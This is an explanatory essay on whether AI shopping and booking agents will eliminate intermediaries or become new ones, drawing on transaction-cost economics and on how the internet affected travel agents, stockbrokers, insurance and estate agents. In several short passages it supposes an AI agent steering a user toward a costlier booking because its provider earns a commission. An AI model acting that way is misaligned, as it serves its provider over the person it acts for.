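# Will AI agents eliminate intermediaries or become powerful new ones?

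## What do intermediaries do, and what changes when software acts for us?

An intermediary is a person, firm or system that stands between the parties to an exchange and earns money by making that exchange easier or safer. Examples include travel agents, estate agents, stockbrokers, wholesalers and online marketplaces. *Market Microstructure and Intermediation* (Spulber, 1996) uses the term for both businesses that buy from suppliers and resell, such as wholesalers, and businesses that only help buyers and sellers meet and transact, such as estate agents.

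Companies now offer AI agents, programs that can search, compare, bargain and pay on someone's behalf. If a program does a travel agent's work for almost nothing, travellers have little reason to pay a travel agent. Economists call it disintermediation when the intermediary drops out and the parties deal directly. But a program that books holidays for millions of people also stands between those people and the hotels, and the company that runs it may gain more power over both than any travel agent had. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on what people pay intermediaries for.

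### Booking a trip

A traveller who wants a week in Lisbon, with a flight, a hotel and a hire car, has to conduct three separate transactions if she books directly, as Rensmann and Klein (2011) point out in their study of the tourism market, *Sarkar, Butler & Steinfield (1995) "Intermediaries and Cybermediaries" Revisited*. She must find out who offers what, compare prices, judge whether the hotel resembles its photographs, and make the dates fit together. If the airline goes bankrupt before she travels, she has to try to recover her money herself. A travel agency, whether a shop or a website, will do most of this in a single transaction and take a fee from her or a commission from the suppliers.

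Not every traveller needs an agency. Rensmann and Klein observe that a budget traveller flying from Frankfurt to London, a well-served route, may go straight to the websites of the no-frills airlines. Suppliers are much more scattered for someone looking for a small hotel or hostel in a big city, who therefore has more reason to use an intermediary.

Economists call the traveller's trouble transaction costs, the costs of using a market. They include finding a partner, comparing, bargaining, checking and enforcing. The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who wanted to explain why companies exist if prices can coordinate production. Inside a company, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it, without any change in prices. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) answered that "there is a cost of using the price mechanism", because people have to discover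 the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for every exchange. A firm replaces many such contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

Coase mentions intermediaries only in passing. He says that specialists who sell price information may reduce the cost of discovering prices but will not eliminate it. His test for the firm is that an entrepreneur has to organise production more cheaply than the market transactions he replaces, because people can always "revert to the open market" if he fails. The same test applies to intermediaries such as travel agents, whose customers can also return to the open market.

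### What the fee pays for

In *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries*, Bailey and Bakos (1997) drew four roles of an intermediary from earlier research (aggregation, trust, facilitation and matching) and illustrated each with travel agents. They warn that the list is incomplete and that the roles overlap. A slightly different division is more useful for asking what software can take over: search and matching, coordination, trust, and liability.

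Search and matching means finding out which suppliers exist and picking one that suits the customer. Bailey and Bakos note that travel agents routinely combine what they know about a customer's needs and the available options. An intermediary that serves many customers and suppliers also sees patterns of demand that no single traveller or hotel could see.

Coordination means fitting several parties into one arrangement and handling the payments and paperwork. Intermediaries add value partly by reducing the number of contacts this takes. If each of *m* buyers contacts each of *n* sellers, they make *m* × *n* contacts, but going through one intermediary reduces that to *m* + *n*. With 1,000 travellers and 200 hotels, the number falls from 200,000 to 1,200. This saving matters only while a contact costs something. Once software can send an enquiry for a fraction of a cent, 200,000 enquiries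 may cost less than the intermediary's fee.

Trust covers checks on quality and identity, such as whether the hotel is what it appears to be and whether the guest will pay. A hotel that cheats one guest may never see that guest again, but it will want more bookings from the agency next week. This gives the agency leverage that the guest lacks, and that advantage has little to do with speed. Bailey and Bakos add that an intermediary can spread the cost of monitoring over many more transactions than any one customer can.

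Liability is the duty to bear the loss when something fails. Bailey and Bakos count it as part of trust, and give the example of travel agents who protect customers if a financially weak airline fails. We treat it separately here because checking makes a loss less likely, while liability determines who pays once it has happened. A program might be excellent at checking but have no money to compensate anyone.

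In travel, the law makes some of this protection compulsory. The EU revised its rules on package holidays in March 2026, in response to the pandemic and the collapse of the tour operator Thomas Cook. EU Transition Pathways reports that the new directive requires refunds within six months in most insolvencies and within nine in more complex ones. According to EUbusiness, holidaymakers will also get clear information on whether a combination of services counts as a package and who is liable if there are problems. A traveller who books the flight, hotel and car herself may pay less than she would for a package but have a weaker claim if something goes wrong.

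### When a program does the booking

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through several steps and can take actions, such as placing an order. A search engine can list flights to Lisbon and a chatbot can suggest an itinerary, but the traveller still has to book. An AI agent could take a request for "a week in Lisbon in May for under $1,500", look up the options, choose a combination and pay for it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an early example, OpenAI's Operator, which was released in January 2025 and used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), describes this as a shift from using tools to "delegating outcomes", and expects that such agents could increasingly act as intermediaries.

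An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes assistant agents, which act for consumers or other buyers, from service agents, which act for sellers or other businesses. The traveller's assistant agent might ask a hotel's service agent whether a room faces the street and whether the price could include a late checkout, questions that most booking forms have no box for. The company that offers an agent to its users is the agent provider. Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which AI agents carry out some or all of the steps.

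Shahidi and colleagues connect this to Coase's transaction costs, which come from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. AI agents can potentially do these tasks at very low marginal cost, and already do several of them imperfectly. The list does not include bearing a loss. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) draw a similar boundary in *The Agentic Economy*. They argue that assistant agents that talk freely to service agents could, in principle, make platforms such as Amazon and Expedia unnecessary. In practice, a traveller may still want somebody to provide trusted suggestions, trip insurance, dispute resolution or compliance with regulations.

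Delegating a task creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to that agent. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. A travel agent, for instance, has a reason to recommend the hotel that pays the highest commission. The traveller can spend time checking prices elsewhere (monitoring), and the travel agent can spend money on a guarantee against bad advice (bonding). Even then, the traveller's choice will usually be somewhat worse for her than the best one available, and Jensen and Meckling call the value of that difference the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

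An AI agent draws no commission for itself, but its provider may. Another problem is that designers cannot specify in advance what an agent should do in every situation. Hadfield and Koh compare this to business contracts, which never cover every contingency, and conclude that although AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Even a well-meaning provider may therefore supply an agent that books the wrong trip. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. The traveller may be unable to state her preferences fully, or the agent may misread those she states. They expect better models to reduce misreading, whereas the difficulty of knowing and saying what one wants may persist.

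### Gone, replaced or one layer deeper

Suppose AI agents arrive in a market where most people use a travel agency. The agency may disappear, so that travellers and hotels deal directly and nobody in between takes a share. An AI agent may replace the agency, and the agent's provider would then collect a subscription or commission from roughly the agency's former position. Or the traveller may instruct an AI agent that books through the same agency website she would have used herself, which adds another intermediary between her and the hotel.

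Writers on electronic commerce named these movements well before AI agents. Chircu and Kauffman (1999), in *Strategies for Internet Middlemen in the Intermediation/Disintermediation/Reintermediation Cycle*, include in intermediation a firm inserting itself between a buyer and an established intermediary, as an agent added on top does. Reintermediation is the arrival of a new intermediary where an old one was removed or weakened, though Chircu and Kauffman use the word only when the displaced firm itself comes back.

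When a program does a travel agency's work, it can be hard to tell whether the intermediary has disappeared or been replaced by another. That depends on who controls the program and how its provider makes money. Rothschild and colleagues imagine a market in which consumers own and manage their assistant agents, which work much as web browsers do today. A traveller with such an agent deals directly with the hotel in the ordinary sense. If the provider instead decides which hotels her agent may contact, or charges hotels for bookings, it has replaced the travel agency as her intermediary.

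These outcomes can also coexist. Rensmann and Klein found that many direct and indirect channels operated side by side in tourism, often with several online intermediaries in one chain.

### When an intermediary survives

Coase's point about reverting to the open market implies that an intermediary survives as long as its fee plus the costs its customer still bears are less than the cost of dealing directly. Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield (1998) apply similar reasoning to producers in *Cybermediaries in Electronic Marketspace*. They argue that a firm takes over an intermediary's job only when doing it in-house, including coordination, costs less in total than using the intermediary.

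They were answering predictions that the internet would eliminate middlemen. They cite a 1995 estimate by Benjamin and Wigand that the price of a high-quality shirt would fall by almost 62% without wholesalers and retailers. Sarkar and colleagues object that such forecasts consider only the link between producer and consumer. Cheaper communication also lowers the cost of dealing with an intermediary, so both direct and intermediated exchange become cheaper. In an earlier version of their model, which Rensmann and Klein review, an exchange can be direct or intermediated before the new technology arrives, and either one afterwards. Only one of the four combinations is disintermediation, and in another a new intermediary enters an exchange that used to be direct. Rensmann and Klein criticise the model for including only one buyer, one seller and one intermediary, and for not explaining when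 to expect each outcome.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. Booking a trip directly costs a traveller $60 in searching and exposes her to a 5% risk of losing $400 because a supplier fails or turns out to be a fraud. That risk costs her $20 on average, so booking directly costs $80 in total. A broker charges $50 and leaves her with $14 of other costs, for a total of $64, so she uses the broker. If an AI agent cuts the cost of searching to $5, booking directly costs $25 and she bypasses the broker.

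If the risk of loss is 20%, her average loss from dealing directly is $80. With the agent's search still costing $5, the total is $85, so she stays with the broker, who still costs $64. The two options cost the same when the risk is just under 15%.

The agent can also work through the broker. Suppose $10 of the $14 is the value of the traveller's time and $4 is the small risk that remains after the broker's checks. If the agent reduces the $10 to $1, the total is $55.

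| Way of booking | Cost at a 5% risk of loss | Cost at a 20% risk of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, by hand | $80 | $140 |
| Through the broker | $64 | $64 |
| Directly, with an AI agent | $25 | $85 |
| AI agent working through the broker | $55 | $55 |

In the safer market, the cheapest arrangement leaves out the broker, while in the riskier one it uses both the agent and the broker. The agent's search costs $5 in both markets.

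However, the figures in the broker's column hold only if the broker can keep its price at $50 when one supplier in five would fail its customers. A broker that simply refunded every loss would pay out about $80 a trip and soon go out of business. To survive at $50, it has to make losses rarer, by knowing which suppliers to avoid or by having enough leverage to make them behave. Averages also understate what protection is worth to a cautious traveller, who might gladly pay $30 to avoid a risk that costs $20 on average.

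The broker could still keep the traveller in the safer market by cutting its fee below $11, which might be feasible if AI agents did much of its work. Direct dealing costs $25 only if the traveller's AI agent is free and chooses well. If it books a room that costs $40 more than an equally good one nearby, because its provider earns a commission or because it misunderstood what she wanted, direct dealing costs $65, a dollar more than using the broker.

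## Which intermediaries did the internet remove, and which survived?

The traveller in the example dropped her broker when an AI agent cut the cost of searching from $60 to $5. The internet caused a similar fall in search costs in real markets. From the mid-1990s, Americans could look up air fares, share prices and insurance premiums at home, and within about a decade they could browse most of the houses for sale in their town. Of the four US trades discussed below, only travel agents clearly declined in number, although many people had expected the intermediaries who had controlled this information to disappear.

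### What people expected

Forecasts about electronic markets are older than the web. *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986) compared two ways of getting a product from one stage of production to the next. In a market, a buyer chooses among many suppliers, while in a hierarchy, managers decide and the buyer has only one supplier, often another part of the same company. Markets tend to have lower production costs, because a supplier can spread the cost of its equipment over more customers, but higher coordination costs, because buyers have to learn about suppliers and protect themselves against dishonest ones.

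Computers reduce the cost of coordination both within firms and in markets, but markets save more because buying from outside suppliers takes more coordination. Suppose a part costs $100 to make in-house plus $10 to coordinate, and $90 to buy from an outside supplier plus $24 to coordinate. The company makes the part itself, for $110 rather than $114. If coordination costs halve, the outside supplier becomes cheaper, at $102 against $105. Malone and colleagues therefore predicted an overall shift from firms towards markets. They made an exception for products that are complex to describe and tailored to one customer, where they expected close electronic links with a single supplier to remain worthwhile.

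This prediction was about firms and did not imply that middlemen would vanish. In Malone and colleagues' most dramatic example, electronic markets made an intermediary more important. They report that computerised reservation systems doubled travel agents' share of airline bookings, from 35% to 70%, at the expense of the airlines' own sales departments.

The same systems also favoured the airlines that owned them. According to Malone and colleagues, United's system at first let travel agents book only United flights. American responded with one that covered all airlines but listed American flights first, and United soon did the same. Other airlines and the regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, eventually forced both to remove the bias, after which the two owners earned substantial fees from carrying their rivals' flights. Malone and colleagues expected other industries to follow the same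 path. They also thought an unbiased market might offer buyers more options than they could handle, so they proposed "automated buyers' agents", programs that would pick a flight by applying the traveller's own rules about cost, departure times and window seats.

The bolder claim, that producers would cut out the middlemen and sell directly to consumers, became common in the 1990s. Benjamin helped spread it through the estimate of shirt prices he published with Rolf Wigand. *Intermediaries and Cybermediaries* (Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield, 1995) argued instead that electronic networks would probably strengthen traditional intermediaries and also produce new ones, which it called cybermediaries.

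Bailey and Bakos conducted case studies of thirteen firms that were already trading online by 1997. They concluded that markets do not necessarily lose their intermediaries when they go online, and found firms taking on new versions of old roles, such as aggregation and matching. These cases show that electronic intermediaries could exist, but they are little help in estimating how many travel agencies or brokers would close over the next twenty years.

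### Travel agents

At the start of 1995, airlines typically paid US travel agents a 10% commission on domestic tickets. That February, Delta capped the commission at $50 for a round trip, and other large airlines did the same. They later reduced the percentage, and in 2002 the major carriers stopped paying standard commissions, so agencies earned nothing from them on a ticket unless they had a special deal. Many agencies began to charge their customers a fee instead.

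Meanwhile, new agencies opened online. Sabre, which had grown out of American Airlines' reservation system, launched Travelocity in 1996, and Microsoft launched Expedia the same year. Travellers who stopped visiting high-street agencies might therefore book directly with the airline or use an online agency instead. In 2015 Expedia bought both Travelocity and Orbitz, another large competitor. That left Booking Holdings, the owner of Booking.com and Priceline, as its only US rival of similar size.

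The number of human travel agents in the US fell by 52% between 2000 and May 2024, from 124,030 to 59,150, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) and *Recognizing sales workers on Salesperson Day* (2025). Total US employment grew by roughly a fifth over the same period.

Both figures come from a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The survey would therefore exaggerate the decline if thousands of agents had lost their jobs and set up on their own. That cannot explain much of the fall, because the Bureau's *Travel Agents* includes the self-employed and still counts only 61,500 jobs in 2025, with self-employed workers holding 12% of them.

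The decline was not steady, and it seems to have stopped. Travel Weekly's *Labor Department forecasts 12 percent drop in travel agent jobs by 2024* reports an official count of 74,100 agents in 2014 and a forecast loss of 8,700 jobs, which would have left about 65,400. *How online booking has changed the travel agent landscape* (Fernández-Arias, 2023), an article for the business-travel company TravelPerk, uses official data to put the fall between 2000 and 2021, a period that includes the start of the pandemic, at about 70%. That implies roughly 37,000 agents in 2021. About 20,000 jobs have returned since then, and the occupation is now only about 6% smaller than the forecast for 2024, which did not account for a pandemic.

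The travel agents who remain earn around 7% more than agents did in 2000, after inflation. Median pay rose from $25,150 in 2000 to $50,160 in May 2025, while consumer prices rose by a little under 90%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects almost no change in employment by 2035, with 61,700 jobs. It expects people to still want advice on unusual destinations and help when a trip goes wrong, although online resources, including AI tools, may limit demand.

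### Stockbrokers

Stockbrokers survived even though their fee for online trades disappeared. In 1998 Charles Schwab, then the best-known discount broker, charged $29.95 for an online trade of up to 1,000 shares. By autumn 2019 the fee was $4.95, and that October Schwab cut it to zero for US shares. Its rivals TD Ameritrade and E\*Trade did the same within days.

The brokers had other sources of income. They earn interest on the cash customers leave in their accounts and collect fees for managing funds and giving advice. Many also accept payment for order flow, which is money a trading firm pays a broker for sending it customers' orders. An investor who pays no commission may therefore still pay through a lower return on idle cash or a slightly worse price for shares. Schwab, TD Ameritrade and E\*Trade, three of the largest online brokers, stopped charging for trades in 2019. A year later,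 Schwab took over TD Ameritrade, and the bank Morgan Stanley bought E\*Trade.

Free trading did not lead to a smaller financial sales force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 269,310 securities, commodities and financial services sales agents in 2000 and 472,300 in May 2024, an increase of 75%. This category is much broader than stockbroking. The 2000 definition includes people who call on businesses to sell financial services and people who advise on loans and taxes, so the number of brokers who take orders for shares by telephone may well have collapsed while the total grew.

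Cheaper trading did not make finance as a whole much cheaper either. *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (Philippon, 2015) estimated the unit cost of financial intermediation in the US, which is the wages and profits of intermediaries divided by the quantity of assets they intermediate, such as loans, shares and deposits. This cost stayed at about 1.5% to 2% a year for some 130 years.

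This measure covers far more than stockbroking, so even a collapse in trading commissions could have little effect on it, and Philippon's data end before commissions reached zero. The measure is still a useful warning against judging an industry by its most visible fee. Customers can see that a trade now costs nothing, but it is much harder for them to see how much the whole chain of banks, funds and brokers takes from their savings each year.

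### Life insurance

Economists have directly measured the internet's effect on life insurance prices. Term life policies, which pay out if the customer dies within a set period, are fairly standard and so easy to compare. Several websites began comparing them in the mid-1990s. According to Chicago Booth's *Life Insurance in the Information Age*, the average annual premium for a renewable one-year policy fell from $3.20 per $1,000 of cover in 1993 to $2.50 in 1997. For $250,000 of cover, that is a fall from $800 to $625.

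Prices might have fallen anyway, for example because people were living longer. In *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, Brown and Goolsbee (2002) used data on individual policies to separate the internet's effect from other causes. They compared prices across groups of customers whose internet use had grown at different rates, controlling for the characteristics of each customer and policy. When the share of a group using the internet rose by ten percentage points, the group's average premium fell by as much as 5%.

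Two further checks support their interpretation. Prices did not fall with internet use before the comparison sites opened, or for types of insurance that the sites left out. If internet users had simply been healthier or better at bargaining, prices should have fallen with internet use in both cases. Brown and Goolsbee estimate that the internet reduced term life prices by 8% to 15% and saved consumers $115 million to $215 million a year. For the customer with $250,000 of cover, that is $64 to $120 off the 1993 premium, a large part of the $175 fall but not all of it.

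The benefits took time to reach everyone. When the sites first appeared, prices varied more among similar customers than they had before, and the spread narrowed only when more people were using the sites.

The study measures what customers paid for insurance, not what agents earned for selling it, but headcounts give some idea of how the agents fared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counted 241,730 insurance sales agents, and the same survey found 469,480 in May 2024, an increase of 94%. The bureau's *Insurance Sales Agents*, which also includes the self-employed, puts the total at 572,600 jobs in 2025 and projects 591,400 by 2035.

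These figures cover every kind of insurance, including car, home and health policies, so they could hide a fall in the number of agents who sell life cover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says demand for agents is reduced because many customers now do their own research and buy online. It still expects employment to grow, because many others lack the time or knowledge to choose a policy. On this evidence, comparison sites made one product cheaper without reducing the total number of insurance agents.

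### Estate agents

Home buyers once depended on an agent to find out what was for sale, but they can now see photographs, prices and past sales on websites such as Zillow. In March 2024 Fortune reported a professor's view that estate agents were "going extinct just like travel agents did", because the internet had made them unnecessary.

So far, home sellers have moved towards using agents. The National Association of Realtors (NAR), the main US trade body for estate agents, surveys recent buyers and sellers every year. GAAR's *NAR 2025 Profile of Home Buyers and Sellers*, a summary by a local association of agents, reports that 91% of sellers used an agent, matching the record high. Owners sold only 5% of homes directly, an all-time low.

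According to the same summary, owners who sell without an agent typically get a lower price. This comparison needs caution because the summary comes from a body that represents agents, and because homes sold by their owners may be cheaper to begin with or may go to a relative or neighbour at a discount. The shares are easier to interpret, and they give no sign that agents are being cut out.

The number of real estate agents also appears to have grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 123,490 real estate sales agents in May 2003 and 190,600 in May 2024, an increase of 54%. This is weaker evidence than the figures for travel agents, because the survey leaves out the self-employed, who make up a large share of real estate agents. House hunters had also been using the internet for several years by 2003.

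Legal action put pressure on real estate agents' commissions. A US home sale usually involves two agents, one for the seller and one for the buyer. By custom, the seller agreed on a total commission with their own agent, who offered part of it to the buyer's agent through a shared database of homes for sale. Sellers argued in a class action that this system made them pay for the buyer's agent and kept commissions high. In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors (NAR) agreed to settle for $418 million, according to *'I don't want to pay a buyer's agent'* (Botros, 2024).

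Since August 2024, the settlement has also barred agents from advertising offers of pay to the buyer's agent in the shared database, and required buyers to sign an agreement stating their agent's pay before the two tour a home together. Sellers can still choose to pay the buyer's agent, but buyers now have a clear opportunity to negotiate the fee.

The brokerage and property website Redfin tracks the commissions buyers' agents receive. The table below combines figures from Redfin's *Buyer’s Agent Commissions Tick Up to Pre-NAR Settlement Levels* and from Inman's *Buyer's Agent Commissions Rebound In Wake Of Settlement* (2025), a trade-press article that reports Redfin's data. The last column shows the commission on a $400,000 home at each rate.

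| Quarter | Average buyer's agent commission | Commission on a $400,000 home |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 2.51% | $10,040 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.38% | $9,520 |
| Third quarter of 2024 (new rules begin) | 2.36% | $9,440 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.43% | $9,720 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.42% | $9,680 |

The commission on such a home fell by $600 between the highest and lowest of these rates, then regained $240 within a year of the new rules. By the third quarter of 2025, the rate was roughly back to its level in early 2024, before the settlement. Redfin (2025) links the rebound to a slower housing market, in which buyers had more bargaining power. The new rules may therefore have pushed commissions down a little while the market pushed them up, and the averages cannot separate the two effects. The averages also come from sales connected to Redfin through its own listings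 or referrals, although Inman notes that they exclude purchases in which a Redfin agent represented the buyer.

Because the commission is a percentage of the sale price, an agent earns more per sale as house prices rise, even if the rate stays the same. A buyer's agent who received 2.5% on a $200,000 home earned $5,000. If the same home now sells for $400,000, an agent who receives 2.42% earns $9,680.

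### Small firms and large ones

The internet also changed which firms get the business, which headcounts and fees don't show. Goldmanis, Hortacsu and colleagues (2010), in *E-Commerce and the Market Structure of Retail Industries*, studied this change among US travel agencies, bookshops and new car dealers. In their model, sellers differ in their costs, and customers differ in how hard they find it to shop around. The internet is represented as making that search easier.

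Suppose the nearest bookshop charges $20 for a book that another shop sells for $17. A customer who would need $5 worth of time to find the cheaper shop buys from the nearest one. If the search takes only $1 worth of her time, she will look further and save $2 overall. As more customers do this, the expensive shop loses sales to the cheaper one, even if people buy as many books as before.

Goldmanis and colleagues found the predicted shifts in market share in all three industries, although the mechanism differed by industry. Business moved towards sellers with lower costs, which were generally the larger ones. Online shopping therefore threatened small travel agencies, bookshops and car dealers more than it threatened their industries as a whole. The data come from the early years of electronic commerce, so they don't show how far this change eventually went.

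This kind of loss may not show up in total sales. If ten small agencies close and one large agency takes all their customers, travellers use intermediaries as often as before but have fewer to choose from. Online travel agencies and discount brokers later consolidated in a similar way through mergers, within about 25 years of the web's arrival.

### The record so far

The table below compares the four cases. Its headcounts include only employees, and those for brokers and insurance agents cover a broader occupation than the one named in the first column.

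| Intermediary | What the internet made cheap | Numbers | Fees | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Looking up fares and booking | Down 52%, from 124,030 (2000) to 59,150 (2024) | Standard airline commission fell from 10% to zero by 2002; many agencies now charge customers a fee | Small agencies lost business to large ones; two groups lead online |
| Stockbrokers | Checking prices and placing orders | Financial sales agents up 75%, from 269,310 (2000) to 472,300 (2024) | Schwab's online commission fell from $29.95 (1998) to zero (2019); brokers earn from interest, advice and order flow | Three large online brokers became parts of two groups in 2020 |
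| Life insurance agents | Comparing premiums | All insurance agents up 94%, from 241,730 (1999) to 469,480 (2024) | The internet cut term life premiums by 8% to 15%; this is the price of cover, not the agent's commission | Still many separate agencies, and 12% of all insurance agents are self-employed |
| Estate agents | Browsing homes for sale | Sales agents up 54%, from 123,490 (2003) to 190,600 (2024) | Buyer's agent commission was 2.51% in early 2023 and 2.42% in late 2025 | Still many local firms; 91% of sellers use an agent |

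## Why did some intermediaries survive?

The internet made information easier to find in all four trades, yet the number of travel agents halved while the other three occupations grew. Easier search alone therefore cannot explain which intermediaries survived. Customers may have stayed because intermediaries coordinate many parties, vouch for quality or pay when something goes wrong. They may also have stayed because licensing rules, control of listings or hidden commissions made intermediaries hard to avoid. Four trades are too few to separate these explanations statistically, but studies of home sales and the attempt to build a financial system without intermediaries narrow them down.

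### Coordination

When 50 buyers and 40 sellers connect through a hub, they need 90 contacts instead of 2,000. That saves about $106 per participant if each contact costs $5, but only 21 cents if each costs one cent. When contacts cost that little, a hub that offers nothing else has to charge very little or shut down.

A hub also benefits from the people who already use it, because buyers and sellers each want to be where the other group is. Economists call this a two-sided market. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, who developed much of the theory in the early 2000s, studied how a platform divides its charges between the two sides. It often charges one side little or nothing because the other side will pay to reach them.

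A cheaper hub can fail merely because it is new, unless people can easily use both it and the established one. Suppose a buyer gains $1 from each seller she can reach. An established hub with all 40 sellers and a $10 fee is worth $30 to her, while a free new hub with four sellers is worth $4. She stays with the established hub, and the sellers stay because she does.

Spulber adds that intermediaries set prices and hold stock. A wholesaler with a full warehouse can supply a shop today even if no manufacturer has anything ready to ship, and better search would not help the shop in that case.

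The coordination explanation fits what happened to the hubs. Many travellers moved from high-street agencies to Expedia or Booking.com, and insurance customers began to use comparison sites. In both cases, a new hub took over some of the old one's work. But coordination does not explain why the number of insurance agents rose, or why 91% of home sellers used an agent when buyers could already browse most homes online for free.

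### Trust

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show what happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a bad one, a "lemon", is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Half the cars are good, but buyers cannot tell which. A buyer will pay at most the average, $7,000, and owners of good cars will refuse to sell at that price. Only lemons remain on the market, so the price falls to $4,000 or less, even though the sale of each good car would have left the buyer and seller $2,000 better off between them.

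A dealer who spends $300 to identify a good car could buy it for $8,500 and sell it for $9,500. The owner and the buyer would each gain $500, and the dealer would keep $700. The dealer could cheat by selling a lemon at the same price, but a dealer who sells 200 cars a year has a reputation to lose, whereas a private owner who sells one every few years has almost none.

*Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser, 1993) shows in a general bargaining model that a middleman can raise overall welfare in a market where buyers can't easily judge quality. Producers may also be tempted to let quality slip once they have customers. *Middlemen as Guarantors of Quality* (Biglaiser and Friedman, 1994) finds that middlemen can reduce this temptation because they can drop a producer whose quality falls, and that goods may sell through them even when this makes selling more expensive.

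However, expert middlemen do not always improve quality. *Middlemen* (Biglaiser and Li, 2018) models a market in which quality depends on the seller's effort, and a middleman may increase or reduce that effort. Effort is lowest when the middleman can judge quality perfectly or when there are many middlemen. Software that inspects goods perfectly would therefore not necessarily lead to better goods.

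Online ratings let sellers build a reputation without a dealer to vouch for them. They work best for things a customer notices soon after paying, such as a noisy hotel room, and are little help in judging whether a tour operator will still be solvent next summer. Someone, usually the marketplace, also has to collect the reviews and remove the fakes, so ratings often move the work of establishing trust from one intermediary to another.

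Trust fits the differences between products better than the other explanations do. A seat on a given flight, a share in a given company and a term life policy from a given insurer are the same whoever sells them. Airlines stopped paying standard commissions on tickets, brokers stopped charging for stock trades, and the internet lowered the price of term life insurance. Every house is different, and commissions on home sales hardly changed.

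Estate agents know about prices and how to conduct a sale, but they do not certify houses, so cautious buyers hire an inspector. Agents also don't seem to use all of their knowledge for their clients. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that agents sold for clients with homes that agents owned themselves. After controlling for the homes' recorded features, they found that the agents' own sold for 3.7% more ($14,800 on a $400,000 home) and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

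This is unsurprising given how agents are paid. Suppose waiting longer would add $10,000 to the price, and the two agencies split a 5% commission equally. The seller would gain $9,500, while her agent's firm would gain $250, of which the agent might keep $150. That gives the agent little reason to hold out for a better offer. Some of the 3.7% may instead reflect features that the data missed, such as better upkeep.

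### Liability

Several arrangements protect a buyer by making someone else pay for a failure, provided that party is still solvent when the claim arrives. When a cardholder disputes a payment for goods that never arrived, her bank can reverse it through a chargeback. The shop's bank then recovers the money from the shop, or usually bears the loss itself if the shop has gone out of business. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Professional insurance pays clients who lose money through a broker's negligence, and some licences require the holder to carry it. A marketplace may promise refunds from its own funds.

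This explains the survival of banks, insurers and tour operators better than the survival of people who sell their products. Life insurance sales and estate agency both grew as occupations, even though the insurer, not the agent, pays the claim when a customer dies, and an estate agent does not normally buy back a house with a leaking roof.

### Licences and listings

In the United States, insurance agents and estate agents need a licence, and stockbrokers have to pass exams and register. All three occupations grew. Most states do not license travel agents, and that occupation shrank.

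Licensing may have protected those three, but governments also tend to license trades in which mistakes are expensive, so trust or liability could produce the same pattern. Licences also don't always keep competitors out. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) describes the requirements for estate agents in Massachusetts as modest. Its data cover 8,888 offices and 35,129 agents in the eastern part of the state from 1998 to 2011. But even if a licence is easy to get, a law that requires a licensed person to handle a sale keeps a person involved, however easy software makes searching.

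Estate agents had another advantage, which was that owners usually had to hire one to list a home in the Multiple Listing Service, the shared database of homes for sale. *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms* (Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magne, 2009) compared homes in that database with homes on FSBOMadison.com, a website in Madison, Wisconsin, where owners sold without an agent. Homes on the website sold for no less, before deducting the agents' commission, but they took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all.

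Hendel and colleagues' result contradicts the impression, encouraged by the real estate agents' trade body, that agents recover their commission by getting a higher price. The result is not conclusive, because owners who choose to sell without an agent may be unusually patient or good at bargaining.

How much the slower sale matters depends on the cost of waiting. Barwick and colleagues use an estimate that owning a home costs 5.3% of its value a year, or $21,200 for a $400,000 home. Avoiding a 5% commission on that home saves the owner up to $20,000, enough to cover about eleven months of waiting. But she has to conduct the viewings and negotiations herself and accept a greater risk of no sale. Many owners would reasonably prefer to pay for speed and certainty. However, they are also paying for access to a database that agents control, and they might pay less if they could list there directly.

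### Steering

In the period Barwick and colleagues studied, agents could see in the shared database what commission each seller offered the buyer's agent, but buyers could not. On a $500,000 home, a 2.5% commission paid the buyer's agency $12,500, while a 2% commission paid it $10,000. A 2007 survey found that the median agent kept 60% of commissions, so an agent whose client chose the home with the 2% commission would earn $1,500 less. Steering means guiding a client towards the option that pays the intermediary more. An agent could do this without lying, for example by never arranging a visit to the home with the 2% commission.

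Barwick and colleagues examined 653,475 listings, of which 59% offered the buyer's agent exactly 2.5% and 31% offered 2%. About 65% of all the listings led to a sale. Listings that offered less than 2.5% were 5 percentage points less likely to sell than comparable homes, and those that did sell took 12% longer but sold for nearly the same price.

Homes with low commissions might sell less often because they are less attractive or their sellers are more patient. Such differences explain part of the gap, which was 9 points before Barwick and colleagues accounted for them. To rule out more of these differences, the researchers compared the same property at times when it carried different commissions. They also paired homes that had the same listing agent in the same year and would earn that agent nearly the same amount, but offered different commissions to the buyer's agent. The listing agent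 had about as much reason to work on one as the other, but the home offering the lower commission was still less likely to sell.

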